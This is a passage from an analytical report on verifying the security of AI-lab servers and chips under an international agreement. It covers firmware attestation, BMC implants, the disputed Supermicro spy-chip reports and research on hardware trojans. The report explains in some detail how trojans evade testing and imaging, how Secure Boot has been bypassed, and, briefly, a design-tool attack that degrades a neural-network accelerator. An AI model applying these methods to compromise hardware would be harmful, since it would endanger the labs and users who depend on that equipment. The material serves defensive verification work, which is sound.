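H is the hash function, and ‖ means the chip joins the two items before hashing them. The value starts at zero when the server is switched on. Software can only add to it, not set it, so altered boot firmware cannot erase the measurement that earlier code took of it. Hiding the alteration would require an addition that brings the final value back to the expected one, and finding one is not practical with a modern hash function.

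An inspector can then ask for a report:

1. The inspector sends the server a new random number.
2. The security chip signs the random number and its recorded values with a private key that should never leave the chip.
3. The inspector checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker.
4. The inspector works out what the values should be from the hashes the firmware makers publish, and compares.

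The random number prevents the server from replaying a report it made before the tampering, but an altered server could still forward the question to a clean one elsewhere in the building and return that server's answer. To rule this out, inspectors need a record, preferably from the factory, of which key belongs to which machine.

The later measurements can be trusted only if the first one can. If the boot firmware measured itself, an altered version could submit the hash of the clean one. Secure Boot, a common feature that blocks unsigned start-up code, has a related gap. It checks only code from outside the boot-firmware chip, so it would not have stopped LoJax, which was inside the chip. ESET originally advised otherwise and published a correction two weeks later. According to WeLiveSecurity, Boot Guard, which starts the checking in Intel's processors, would have stopped the infected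 machine from starting if the machine had had it and the maker had configured it properly.

### What a matching report does and doesn't prove

If the security chip is sound, a matching report proves that the code the chip measured at start-up was the code the maker published. This is much better evidence than a version number. If iLO 4 had supported this kind of attestation, iLOBleed's false updates would have produced a mismatch.

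The report doesn't prove that the maker's code is safe. A server with AMI's flawed firmware would have matched AMI's published values, and so would one whose firmware had been given a backdoor on AMI's build system, as SolarWinds's software was on its own. Genuine code can also be misused. In September 2026, the CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026) warned that some makers had left a diagnostic program in their boot firmware that an intruder could use to get around Secure Boot.

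It also doesn't prove that the maker's signing key is safe. Someone who steals the key can sign altered firmware that servers will accept. The altered firmware's hash still wouldn't match any on the published list, so inspectors should compare hashes rather than rely on a valid signature. But a thief with access to the maker's systems may also be able to add the altered firmware's hash to that list.

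An attacker can bypass Secure Boot without stealing a signing key. According to Binarly (2026), a flawed program was signed with a Microsoft key that many makers' devices trust, so an attacker could use the program to bypass Secure Boot on any of those devices. Microsoft responded by adding 14 hashes to the list of programs that Secure Boot must block. Inspectors should therefore check that a server has the current version of this list as well as the approved firmware.

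Measurements also cover only part of the server. They describe what loaded at start-up, so they may not change if an intruder breaks in an hour later. Moore found BMCs on which an intruder with administrator access could plant persistent code through the configuration files, without changing the firmware, and a reset did not remove it. Attestation that measured only the firmware would have missed this code. A report from the main processor also contains little information about a disk or network card that produces no report of its own.

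### When the attacker can hold the machine

In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from server processors in machines they physically held. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that passes the inspector's checks. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that the affected features are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

AMD has since taken the same position. In August 2026 it disclosed that an attacker could roll back the security processor in certain servers to older firmware, restoring a flaw AMD had patched in 2024. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) says the attack needs physical access and is outside the intended protection, though AMD was providing extra safeguards.

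The makers' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind, who rent servers in a guarded data centre and worry about other tenants or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It suits an international agreement less well, because the host state has physical access to its labs' servers for years. If it wanted to hide poor security from inspectors, it could give its engineers as much time with the machines as they needed. A third country trying to steal the weights would find it harder to get access, but might do so through an insider or during shipping.

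Attestation is therefore better evidence about remote intruders than about the host. Inspectors can reduce the difference by sealing the servers' cases and by choosing at the last moment which servers will produce reports. Neither measure helps against a key that somebody extracted before the inspectors sealed the cases.

### Open roots of trust and outside reviewers

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. Chip designers can build it into processors, accelerators and other chips, where it takes the first measurement and holds the attestation key. Its circuit design and firmware are public.

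Caliptra, a root of trust with a public design, would help two states that distrust each other, because engineers from each could study the same design and argue about specific lines of it. With a closed root of trust, they have only the maker's assurance. But Caliptra is one small block in a much larger chip, and the rest of the chip's design usually stays secret. Reading the public design also doesn't show that the factory built the chip to match it.

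Open firmware has a similar appeal for BMCs. Moore expects OpenBMC, an open-source project, to become the norm, and says that Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and the largest cloud companies use it. Outsiders can read OpenBMC and, in principle, rebuild it. Each maker adds its own code, though, so inspectors need the source of the version on the server they are inspecting. Openness also didn't prevent a flaw with the highest possible severity score, which Google's researchers found in OpenBMC in 2021.

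For closed firmware, the best existing scheme is S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, launched in 2023. A device maker shows its source code to an approved outside firm, which reviews it and publishes a short report that includes a hash of the firmware version. An inspector could compare that hash with the one in a server's attestation report. If they match, someone other than the maker has examined that version of the code.

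Firmware review fills part of the biggest gap in attestation, but it can miss things. Moore gave one section of BMC firmware to eight AI models and compared their results on twelve points his team had checked by hand. All eight models found six of the points, but two turned up in only one model's results. Human reviewers may well differ as much. An agreement could let each state choose its own reviewers for the same firmware, which would catch more mistakes and make it harder for either side to dismiss the findings.

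Source review would also miss a backdoor added during the build, like the one at SolarWinds, and few firmware makers offer the reproducible builds that could reveal one. Each update needs a new review, and a lab cannot safely wait months for the review when attackers are already using the flaw the update fixes.

### Reading the memory chips with outside equipment

Inspectors can switch the server off, disconnect its power, attach their own reader to a memory chip on the board and copy the firmware. The suspect code isn't running, so it cannot falsify the copy. LoJax and iLOBleed were both stored in such chips, and comparing a copy with clean firmware of the same version would have exposed either.

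Reading one chip is quick, since the BMC firmware in one of the Supermicro boards that Ivanov studied fits in 64 megabytes. Opening the server and reaching the chip takes longer and can damage the board. The comparison also needs some care because serial numbers, settings and logs legitimately differ between servers. Inspectors should examine those areas separately instead of skipping them, given what Moore found in configuration files.

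The method works well on the main board's BMC and boot firmware, which are among the most useful places for an intruder. It works less well on some other components. Some makers encrypt their firmware, so a copy is unreadable and may differ from one server to the next. Some chips keep firmware in the same package as the processor and block outside readers. Disks store part of their firmware in areas that can normally be reached only through the disk's own firmware.

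The clean copy used for comparison still usually comes from the maker, so reading the firmware directly detects only changes made after it left the maker, such as through interdiction or a break-in at the lab.

Sampling works better for this check than for finding a single intercepted server, because an intruder who reaches a lab's management network may well alter many BMCs. If 5% of a lab's servers had altered firmware, inspectors who read the chips in 100 randomly chosen servers would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one altered server. A careful intruder would alter only one or two servers, and the inspectors would probably miss them.

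Labs have a legitimate reason to object to an inspector leaving with a copy of a BMC's memory, because the copy could expose the lab's administrator passwords. The standard login method for BMCs requires them to store passwords in a recoverable form, and Moore found that one key in Supermicro's public firmware unlocked the stored passwords on a range of its controllers. The two states could keep the memory reader and the copies in the building, do the comparison there under both sides' supervision, and have the lab change its passwords before reconnecting the servers.

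## The disputed reports of spy chips in Supermicro servers

Copying the contents of a server's firmware chips would not reveal an extra chip soldered elsewhere on the board. Bloomberg Businessweek (2018) reported that Chinese spies had added such chips to server boards made by Supermicro, a Californian company that was one of the largest sellers of these boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report. Bloomberg has not retracted it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

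### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

According to the report, Amazon learned of the chips in 2015, when it was considering buying Elemental Technologies, an Oregon company that sold video servers built on Supermicro boards. Elemental sent several servers to Ontario for an outside security company to test. The testers found that the boards contained a chip not much bigger than a grain of rice that was not part of the original design. Amazon told the US authorities, who investigated in secret and concluded that a unit of the Chinese army had arranged for subcontractors' factories in China to add the chips. One official said the attack had affected almost 30 companies.

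Bloomberg named Apple as another victim. Three senior insiders said Apple had found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in the summer of 2015. Apple stopped buying from Supermicro the following year, for reasons it described as unrelated.

The report relied on 17 anonymous people who, in Bloomberg's words, confirmed "the manipulation of Supermicro's hardware and other elements of the attacks". This wording leaves it unclear how many of them knew about the chips themselves. The 17 included six current or former national security officials, three Apple insiders and two people at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. ServeTheHome, a server review site, suggested that the other six were former Supermicro employees. Bloomberg had cited those employees on the language people spoke at the company's offices and never claimed that they had seen any tampering.

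A second Bloomberg article that month described a different altered Supermicro server and named its source, the security specialist Yossi Appleboum. He told ServeTheHome he was angry about how Bloomberg had presented his findings. He said the problem affected many manufacturers and that someone had probably altered the equipment on its way to the data centre. That would be interdiction, which leaked NSA documents show does happen, rather than tampering at the factory.

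### What Bloomberg added in 2021

The same two reporters returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which drew on interviews with more than 50 people and described three separate attacks involving Supermicro products (Robertson and Riley, 2021).

| Alleged attack | What the attackers altered | Who described it | Response on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Pentagon, found in 2010 | Boot firmware in thousands of servers | Six unnamed former senior officials | The NSA "cannot confirm" that it happened |
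| On Intel, 2014 | A download on Supermicro's update site | People who saw an Intel presentation about it | Intel confirmed a problem in "non-Intel software" on two systems; Supermicro could not verify Intel's concern |
| On several companies, the subject of FBI warnings in 2015 | Server boards, by adding a chip | Unnamed former officials, and several named people whom others had told about it | Supermicro has never found such a chip, and nobody has told it of one |

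The Intel case is the best supported because Intel acknowledged an incident, although it didn't say where the malware came from. It also has the least to do with hardware, since the malware arrived in a file from the update site. SUNBURST reached SolarWinds' customers in much the same way, but the attackers in the Intel case seem to have aimed the malware at individual machines.

Robertson and Riley had changed their 2018 account of the added chips and now reported that the FBI had found them with help from American intelligence agencies. Two former officials said that investigators had detected small batches of altered boards over time and that many Supermicro products were unaffected. Robertson and Riley offered no new evidence that Apple or Amazon had found anything, and wrote that no customer had acknowledged finding a malicious chip on a Supermicro board.

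Some sources now gave their names. Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip designer Altera, said FBI agents had told him in 2015 about a chip that contacted China and affected thousands of servers, which is hard to reconcile with small batches. Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, had heard about the chips from Air Force officials, and Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, had heard about them from a colleague. Mike Janke, an investor, came closest to first-hand knowledge, saying that two security companies he advised had examined altered boards for the government and shared some of their findings with him. But the companies were not allowed to speak publicly, and none of the four men claimed to have seen a chip himself.

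### What each party denied

Apple's denial was the broadest. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips, "hardware manipulations" or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server. It also said that it had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. The last point matters because a secret legal order would be the obvious reason for a company to deny a true report. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and concluded that the infection was accidental.

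Bruce Sewell, who had recently retired as Apple's general counsel, said he had also contacted his counterpart at the FBI in 2017, after Bloomberg's first questions, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Security Services Deny Knowledge Of China Server Hack Probe*.

AWS's security chief, Steve Schmidt, gave Amazon's denial in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, which addressed the details of the Elemental purchase. He wrote that Amazon had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards in any Elemental or Amazon system, and had not taken part in a government investigation. He also wrote that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, that it identified no such problem, and that Bloomberg had never seen it.

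Supermicro's denials covered only what the company knew. Supermicro (2018) denied ever finding a malicious chip or hearing of one from a customer. After the second report, Supermicro (2021) added that neither the US government nor any customer had contacted it about the alleged investigations. That statement doesn't contradict Robertson and Riley, who wrote that the FBI had kept its investigation secret from the company.

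US officials mostly said they had no evidence of the reported chips, which is weaker than saying that nothing had happened. The Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, said he had seen no evidence but that "we're not taking anything for granted", according to CyberScoop's *Coats* (2018). Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, went further by looking for support for the reports. He said he had "pretty great access" but could not find a lead within the government, CyberScoop's *NSA official* reported. In 2021 the NSA stood by its earlier comments.

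The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments made by AWS and Apple". It endorsed the companies' own checks and did not claim to have examined any servers. Its statement did not cover Supermicro's other customers, and ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* pointed out that the statement did not categorically rule out the chips.

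### The investigation Supermicro commissioned

Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm in October 2018 and announced the result on 11 December. In a letter to customers, Supermicro (2018) said the firm had tested "a representative sample" of its boards. The sample included the type pictured in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies the article named, and newer models. After physically examining the boards and running functional tests, the firm found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware", according to the passage quoted in BloombergQuint's *Super Micro Says Third-Party Test Found No Malicious Hardware*.

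A source told Reuters that the firm was Nardello & Co and that it had also examined Supermicro's software and design files. Checking the design files was sensible because comparing the boards with their drawings would not have revealed a chip that somebody had added to the design itself.

News outlets described the sample differently. 9to5Mac (2018) wrote that Nardello had tested samples of the boards supplied to Apple and Amazon, while techpartner.news' *Super Micro audit found no malicious chips in motherboards* referred to versions that Supermicro had sold to the two companies. The second description could also fit boards of the same model that had never left Supermicro's warehouse. Clean results from those boards would be good evidence against tampering with the whole model, but would not show whether a few units had been altered for one customer. Engadget (2018) raised the same possibility.

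Supermicro did not answer when Robertson and Riley later asked who had chosen the samples. A company that pays for an investigation of itself and also picks the boards is unlikely to satisfy sceptics. The result still carries some weight because Supermicro offered customers more detail on request, and its largest customers had the money and the motive to check the findings on their own boards.

### Many sources and no board

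How much 17 sources, or 50, can prove depends on where each of them got the information. If the FBI briefed dozens of people on one assessment, all of them would later give reporters similar accounts, whether or not the assessment was correct. Because of the sources' anonymity, readers cannot tell who saw a board and who heard about one in a meeting. The officials may have had good reasons to withhold their names, since some of the information was classified.

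Business Insider (2018) quotes Bloomberg as saying that its reporters and editors vetted the story thoroughly. MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* (2018) reports that Supermicro's chief executive joined Apple's Tim Cook and the head of AWS, Andy Jassy, in calling for a retraction. Bloomberg's refusal to retract the story suggests that it trusts its sources, but it is weak evidence that the story is true, because a retraction would have been humiliating and Bloomberg has published nothing that outsiders could test.

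The companies had more to lose from a false statement. Krebs on Security (2018) observed that the denials would be hard for them to take back. Apple repeated its denial to Congress, and Supermicro sent its October letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can punish companies that mislead investors. Dozens of engineers, lawyers and managers would have known about a discovery like the one Bloomberg described, and at least one of them would probably have kept a photograph of it.

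In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) thought the attack plausible but not real. His first objection was also that a picture would already have appeared if anyone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers. He added that there are easier and less conspicuous ways to put a backdoor in networking equipment. The attacks that Robertson and Riley described at the Pentagon and Intel are examples, since altered firmware or a poisoned download leaves no foreign object on the board. A separate chip can survive when the owner replaces the firmware, which is an advantage for a spy, but it also stays on the board as evidence.

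Two of the experts named in the 2018 article distanced themselves from it. Joe Grand, a hardware specialist, said he had spoken to Bloomberg more than a year earlier about how hard such implants are to find, and had seen no proof of this attack. ServeTheHome also reports that Grand expected defenders to notice the chips' network traffic, which nobody seems to have done. Joe FitzPatrick, the hardware trainer, said in an interview that the attack as Bloomberg presented it did not make sense.

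Many companies searched for the chips after the first report, and Joyce said none of his contacts in industry had found anything. OVH, a large French hosting company that used many Supermicro boards, checked its own equipment and found no tampering. These searches are some evidence against the reports, but they would be stronger evidence if the companies had known exactly what to look for. Several executives who said they had received official warnings told Robertson and Riley that the warnings contained too little detail to help them find a chip.

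The best evidence for this kind of hardware attack concerns another manufacturer, Lenovo. In a US criminal case in 2010, Lee Chieffalo, who had managed a Marine network centre in Iraq, testified that the military had bought Lenovo laptops with a chip that recorded data and sent it to China. Three former officials confirmed to Bloomberg that a chip had been added. Lenovo said it had not known about the testimony and that the military had never told it of any security concern. Sworn testimony from a named witness is stronger evidence than anything public about Supermicro's boards, but nobody has publicly produced a chip in either case.

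On the public evidence, the claim that Apple and Amazon found spy chips in 2015 is probably false. The claim that US officials warned some companies about Supermicro hardware is more believable, because several people have made it under their own names. But the warnings show only that officials were worried, and perhaps that they had intelligence they believed. They don't show that the officials had an altered board or, if they did, that they interpreted it correctly.

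### Demonstrations that an added chip can work

Supermicro told customers in October 2018 that it was "practically impossible" to add a working component without its factory checks catching it, according to SecurityWeek's *Super Micro to Customers*. The company argued that an outsider would not know the board's design in enough detail. That argument looked weaker in May 2019, when Supermicro told investors that intruders had been in its network at various times between 2011 and 2018. The intruders may have had the opportunity to take board designs, though there is no public evidence that they did. Supermicro said the intrusions had no material effect on its products.

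Independent researchers have since shown that an added component can compromise a device. In December 2018, Trammell Hudson demonstrated at a hacker conference in Germany that extra hardware attached to a Supermicro board could make its BMC run his code. In October 2019, WIRED reported that Monta Elkins had soldered a chip costing about $2 inside a Cisco firewall and gained administrator control of it. His equipment cost less than $200 in total.

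These experiments show that such an implant could work. They don't make it much more likely that China used one, because Hudson and Elkins would have got the same results whether or not anyone had tampered with a Supermicro board. Each of them also had the equipment on his own bench, whereas the attackers in Bloomberg's account had to get chips through a factory and its inspections, deliver the boards to the right customers, and send data out of well-guarded networks for months without anyone noticing.

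If Elkins could add a working chip for $200, so could someone who wanted to frame a manufacturer or a rival state. A photograph of an altered board would therefore not be enough evidence on its own, though it would have impressed almost everyone in 2018.

### What evidence would settle it

Joyce asked for somebody with first-hand knowledge who could "hand us a board", AppleInsider (2018) reported. To be convincing, the board would need a serial number that matched Supermicro's sales records and a record of who had held it since it left the factory. Independent laboratories would compare it with an unaltered board of the same version and with the original design files. They would then remove the extra part, open it and show what it did. If several boards from different customers had the same part, it would be much harder to argue that somebody had planted it after delivery.

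Even then, investigators might not be able to tell from the board who was responsible. They would need factory records or witnesses to show whether someone added the part during manufacture or shipping, and further evidence to connect it to the Chinese government.

Records could also settle some of the claims without anyone examining a board. Amazon could publish the security report on Elemental, and Supermicro could publish the full Nardello report with the serial numbers of the boards tested. The US government could declassify what the FBI told companies in 2015 and let the two firms that Janke advised describe what they examined. The 2021 account of added chips would no longer be credible if the FBI's files had no record of an altered board, while a record of one would mean that most of the official statements of 2018 needed explaining.

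No such board or record appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Supermicro drew attention in those years for flaws Binarly found in how its BMCs check updates. Those flaws were in the company's own firmware and are not evidence of added chips.

### What an unproven accusation would do to an agreement

One well-documented altered board could prove Bloomberg right, but inspectors could not rule out the existence of such a board by finding only clean ones. In an October 2018 letter, Supermicro asked customers to appreciate "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen". If Bloomberg's sources were telling the truth, they also had difficulty proving it, because the evidence was classified and they could not show it to anyone. Whether or not the report was true, an outsider in 2018 would have seen much the same thing: anonymous officials, firm denials and no altered board.

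An accusation can do great damage before anyone establishes whether it is true. Supermicro's shares lost more than 40% of their value after the first report and recovered only slightly in the following weeks. According to DCD, a data-centre trade publication, the company later moved manufacturing out of China because the reports worried its customers. Joyce feared that government and industry were "chasing shadows" when they could have been dealing with real threats.

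The same thing could happen under an agreement on AI security. Suppose the verifying state announces that its intelligence service has learned of altered boards in a lab's servers. The lab opens 200 servers and finds nothing, and the verifying state replies that the lab opened the wrong ones. The verifying state may be unable to identify the right servers without exposing a spy, but it could give the same excuse if the accusation were false. The host state has no good way to tell whether the accusation is true, and may suspect that it is a pretext to take its hardware apart.

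A state that finds an implant may also choose not to disclose it. Robertson and Riley reported that US leaders decided in 2013 to leave the altered firmware in the Pentagon's servers and keep the discovery secret, so that American spies could learn what China intended. The NSA has not confirmed this, but intelligence services do have such motives. A verifying state that found an implant in a rival's lab might prefer to study it, or even use it, and its inspectors' clean report would then be very weak evidence that the lab was secure.

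An agreement could reduce these problems by setting rules for accusations in advance. A state that alleged tampering would have to tell a joint technical panel which model of board to examine, where on it to look and what the altered part looked like. Both states would choose the boards and seal them before a laboratory opened any. If the accuser refused to give those details, the lab could still take precautions, but the other state could not treat the allegation as a breach. Some true accusations would fail under this rule because the intelligence behind them was too sensitive to share. Without the rule, either state could stall the agreement at any time with a claim that nobody could check.

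## Altered chips, destructive testing and what a clean sample proves

An extra chip on a server board is a separate object, and anyone who finds one can photograph it. A hardware trojan is harder to find because it is hidden in a chip's circuit, among billions of legitimate parts. Inspectors usually have to destroy a chip to see its circuit in enough detail, so they must infer what the lab's other chips contain from the ones they destroyed.

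### Where a trojan can enter

In the NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) follow a chip from concept to disposal. They conclude that an attacker can add a trojan only before packaging, during design, integration or manufacturing.

During design, engineers describe the circuit in code, and software tools turn the code into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. An attacker who controls one of these tools can change the circuit without touching the engineers' code, much as SUNSPOT changed Orion during the build. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates this with FINN, a tool that turns a neural network into an accelerator circuit. The added logic made the network less accurate, and no check in the design process detected it.

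During integration, designers add circuit blocks from other companies, such as a memory controller, because designing everything themselves would take too long. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* compares chip design to software and thinks it is much easier to put a trojan in one of these blocks than to add it at the factory.

At the factory, an attacker could change the photomasks (the stencils that print the circuit), the chemical treatment of the silicon or the metal wiring, according to *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024), written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

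Rekhi and colleagues consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer. On their ten-point scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, though the scale only ranks threats. The designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. They argue that a manufacturer has to add parts that somebody may notice, but researchers have described factory changes that add no parts.

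### Why a chip with a trojan passes its tests

A chip maker tests each chip by feeding it known inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. This works well for manufacturing defects, since a broken transistor tends to cause errors repeatedly. But a trojan usually has a trigger, which is activated by a rare event, and a payload, which does the harm. Until that event occurs, the chip gives correct outputs.

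If a trojan's trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A trigger can also require several events in a certain order, which makes exhaustive testing even less practical. A lab's own work is very unlikely to produce the trigger number by chance, so an inspector who watched the lab's accelerators train a model correctly for a month would learn almost nothing about whether they contained trojans.

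Some researchers use machine learning to look for suspicious patterns in a circuit design before manufacture. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) put trojan-like patterns into designs as large as those in industry, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Public benchmarks consist of much smaller, hand-made circuits, so good results on them are weak evidence that a detector would work on a commercial chip.

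### The dopant and A2 demonstrations

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) described a trojan that adds no parts. Chip makers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how each transistor conducts. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix their output at one value without altering any wire or outline in the designer's layout.

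Becker and colleagues worked out the attack on the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use such numbers to make encryption keys. The change could make the output depend on only 32 random bits and still pass NIST's statistical tests. An attacker who knew about the change would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which is easy for a computer. The altered design also passed the generator's self-test, which processes a fixed input and compares a checksum of the result with a stored value. They concluded that self-tests are good at detecting defects but not trojans. They expected a real attacker to have most difficulty understanding the design and the test procedure.

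They also expected the dopant change to be extremely hard to see under a microscope. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) reported that electron and ion-beam microscopes can distinguish the dopants. But the laboratory has to photograph a layer that may need 16 times as many images as a wiring layer.

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a manufactured processor with a working trojan. The researchers put the trojan circuit, which can be as small as one logic gate, in an empty part of the layout. The circuit stores a little electric charge whenever a certain wire switches, and the charge leaks away during normal work. A program written for the purpose can make the charge build up until the circuit gives that program full control of the processor. The ordinary programs that the researchers ran as tests did not trigger the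 trojan. Design-checking software could not fully simulate it, because such software treats signals as ones and zeros and does not model stored charge.

Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between evading tests and evading microscopes. A dopant change is hard to see, but it can only alter existing circuits, so it is difficult to give it an elaborate trigger, and ordinary tests are more likely to expose it. Elaborate triggers usually need more parts, which a microscope can find. A2 was an attempt to fit an elaborate trigger into a very small space. Inspectors should use both methods, since a trojan that evades one may be easier to find with the other.

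### No publicly confirmed case

In 2013, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a "real" hardware trojan and that all the examples came from universities. Sahu still reported "a striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" in May 2024. The researchers in the 2025 and 2026 studies also made their own trojans.

Sahu suggests several explanations. Good trojans are very hard to detect, attackers may find the risk too high for the likely reward, a trojan can look like an honest mistake, and companies are reluctant to disclose what they find. If the risk deters attackers, trojans are rare, but the other explanations would allow them to be fairly common. Trojans seem more likely to be rare for ordinary targets, because an attacker at a factory may wait years for the altered chip to reach its victim, while a flaw in a server's BMC can give access the same day. But a leading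 AI lab is a more rewarding target than most, and a state with influence over a chip designer would face less risk than an outsider.

The answer also depends on what counts as a backdoor. Sahu argues that Intel's Management Engine can be considered one. It is a small separate computer that Intel has built into nearly all its processor chipsets since 2008. It has wide access to the rest of the machine, and outsiders cannot audit its code. Intel says it is not a backdoor, and it is not a trojan in the sense used here, since Intel put it there openly for remote administration. But two states could examine the same chip, agree on everything in it and still disagree about whether the maker had planted something.

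### A search for 40 changes in four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a laboratory could find small changes in complete chips. To reduce bias, the researchers split into a red team, which made the changes, and a blue team, which had to find them.

The researchers used four chips from progressively newer manufacturing processes, which the industry names in nanometres (smaller numbers mean smaller parts). Each chip's logic is built from small standard circuits called cells. The red team made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file, so that the genuine chip no longer matched it. Four changes imitated an attacker adding a cell in an empty space, and six imitated one replacing a cell with another. In total, the red team changed 40 of 3.4 million cells, or about one in 85,000.

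The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the cells, photographed them with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the design file.

| Process | Cells in the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
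| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, a very good result, and the software needed at most about five hours per chip. The team found every added cell, which suggests it might also have noticed an addition like A2's. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells in the newest chip. That chip also produced most of the false alarms. An analyst has to check each alarm, and many were caused by dust or debris on the chip.

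### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

The red team chose its replacement cells at random, but a real attacker would pick cells that looked like the originals. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same images to examine how closely two cells with different functions can resemble each other.

They combined up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the types by the positions of their vias, tiny metal contacts that appear as bright dots. This method also found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed in the original search, and reduced the false alarms for replaced cells in the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91. But it produced more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip because it misidentified bright specks as vias.

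More worryingly, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with identical patterns of vias. There were five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 90 nm and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm. In most pairs, the two cells had opposite functions, such as passing a signal on unchanged and inverting it. If an attacker swapped two such cells, the laboratory would find almost no sign of it in the microscope images.

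To show that a swap could matter, the researchers laid out a small processor and worked out that replacing just two cells in its 28 nm version would let any program perform any operation, including reading secret keys or bypassing a computer's firmware checks. They did not manufacture the altered processor. This trojan had no trigger, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would have discovered it. A version with a trigger would need many more changes.

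Sharper images would solve only part of the problem, because the cells have become more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between cells with the same width but different functions was about 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue in newer processes, though they had cells from only one 28 nm process. More expensive imaging that shows the dopants might distinguish some of the pairs.

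Chip designers can solve this more cheaply by avoiding the ambiguous cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm processor increased its area by 0.013% and changed its speed and power use by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like any cell in the design. Two states could ask for this in future accelerators, but it would not help inspectors with the chips a lab already has.

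### The design file as a reference sample

The blue team could recognise a changed cell only because it had a design file showing what should be there. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that without a trusted reference, the interpretation of such images "becomes subjective and error-prone". Dorschel and colleagues assume that the design file was clean when it left the designer. If a trojan came from a design tool or a bought-in block, it is already in the file, and the altered chip will match the file.

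Without a trusted design file, inspectors could still compare chips with one another. For example, they could measure how much power each chip uses during the same task and investigate any that stand out. This misses a trojan that all the chips share. To find one, inspectors need a chip they know to be clean, and Becker and colleagues ask how they would get it. Inspectors could measure a few chips, then destroy and image them to confirm that they were clean, and keep the measurements as the reference. But confirming that they were clean also requires a trusted design file.

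A lab doesn't normally have the design files for its accelerators, which are among the chip designer's most valuable secrets. If a Chinese lab uses Nvidia chips, Nvidia can supply a file, and American inspectors may be satisfied when the chips match it. The Chinese government would learn less from a match, because it suspects that Nvidia or an American agency put something in the design itself. The Americans would have the same problem with accelerators that Huawei designs in China.

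### How far the research reaches AI accelerators

The newest chip in these imaging studies came from a 28 nm process, which factories introduced around 2011. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, from 2022, belongs to the 5 nm generation and measures 814 square millimetres. The blue team took about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years for an H100, whose smaller parts would also require more detailed images. A well-funded laboratory could shorten this by using many microscopes or examining only the most sensitive parts of the chip. At the same false-alarm rate, a chip with a thousand times as many cells as the 28 nm chip would produce about 360,000 false alarms.

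Research on newer processes has looked at designs before manufacture. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, published in 2025, describes a contest on layouts for a 7 nm process, the generation used for Nvidia's 2020 A100 accelerator. Four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to leave no room for a trojan, while three attackers looked for ways to insert one. Even the best-optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The contest shows that trojans remain possible in a fairly modern process, but it did not test whether anyone could find them in finished chips.

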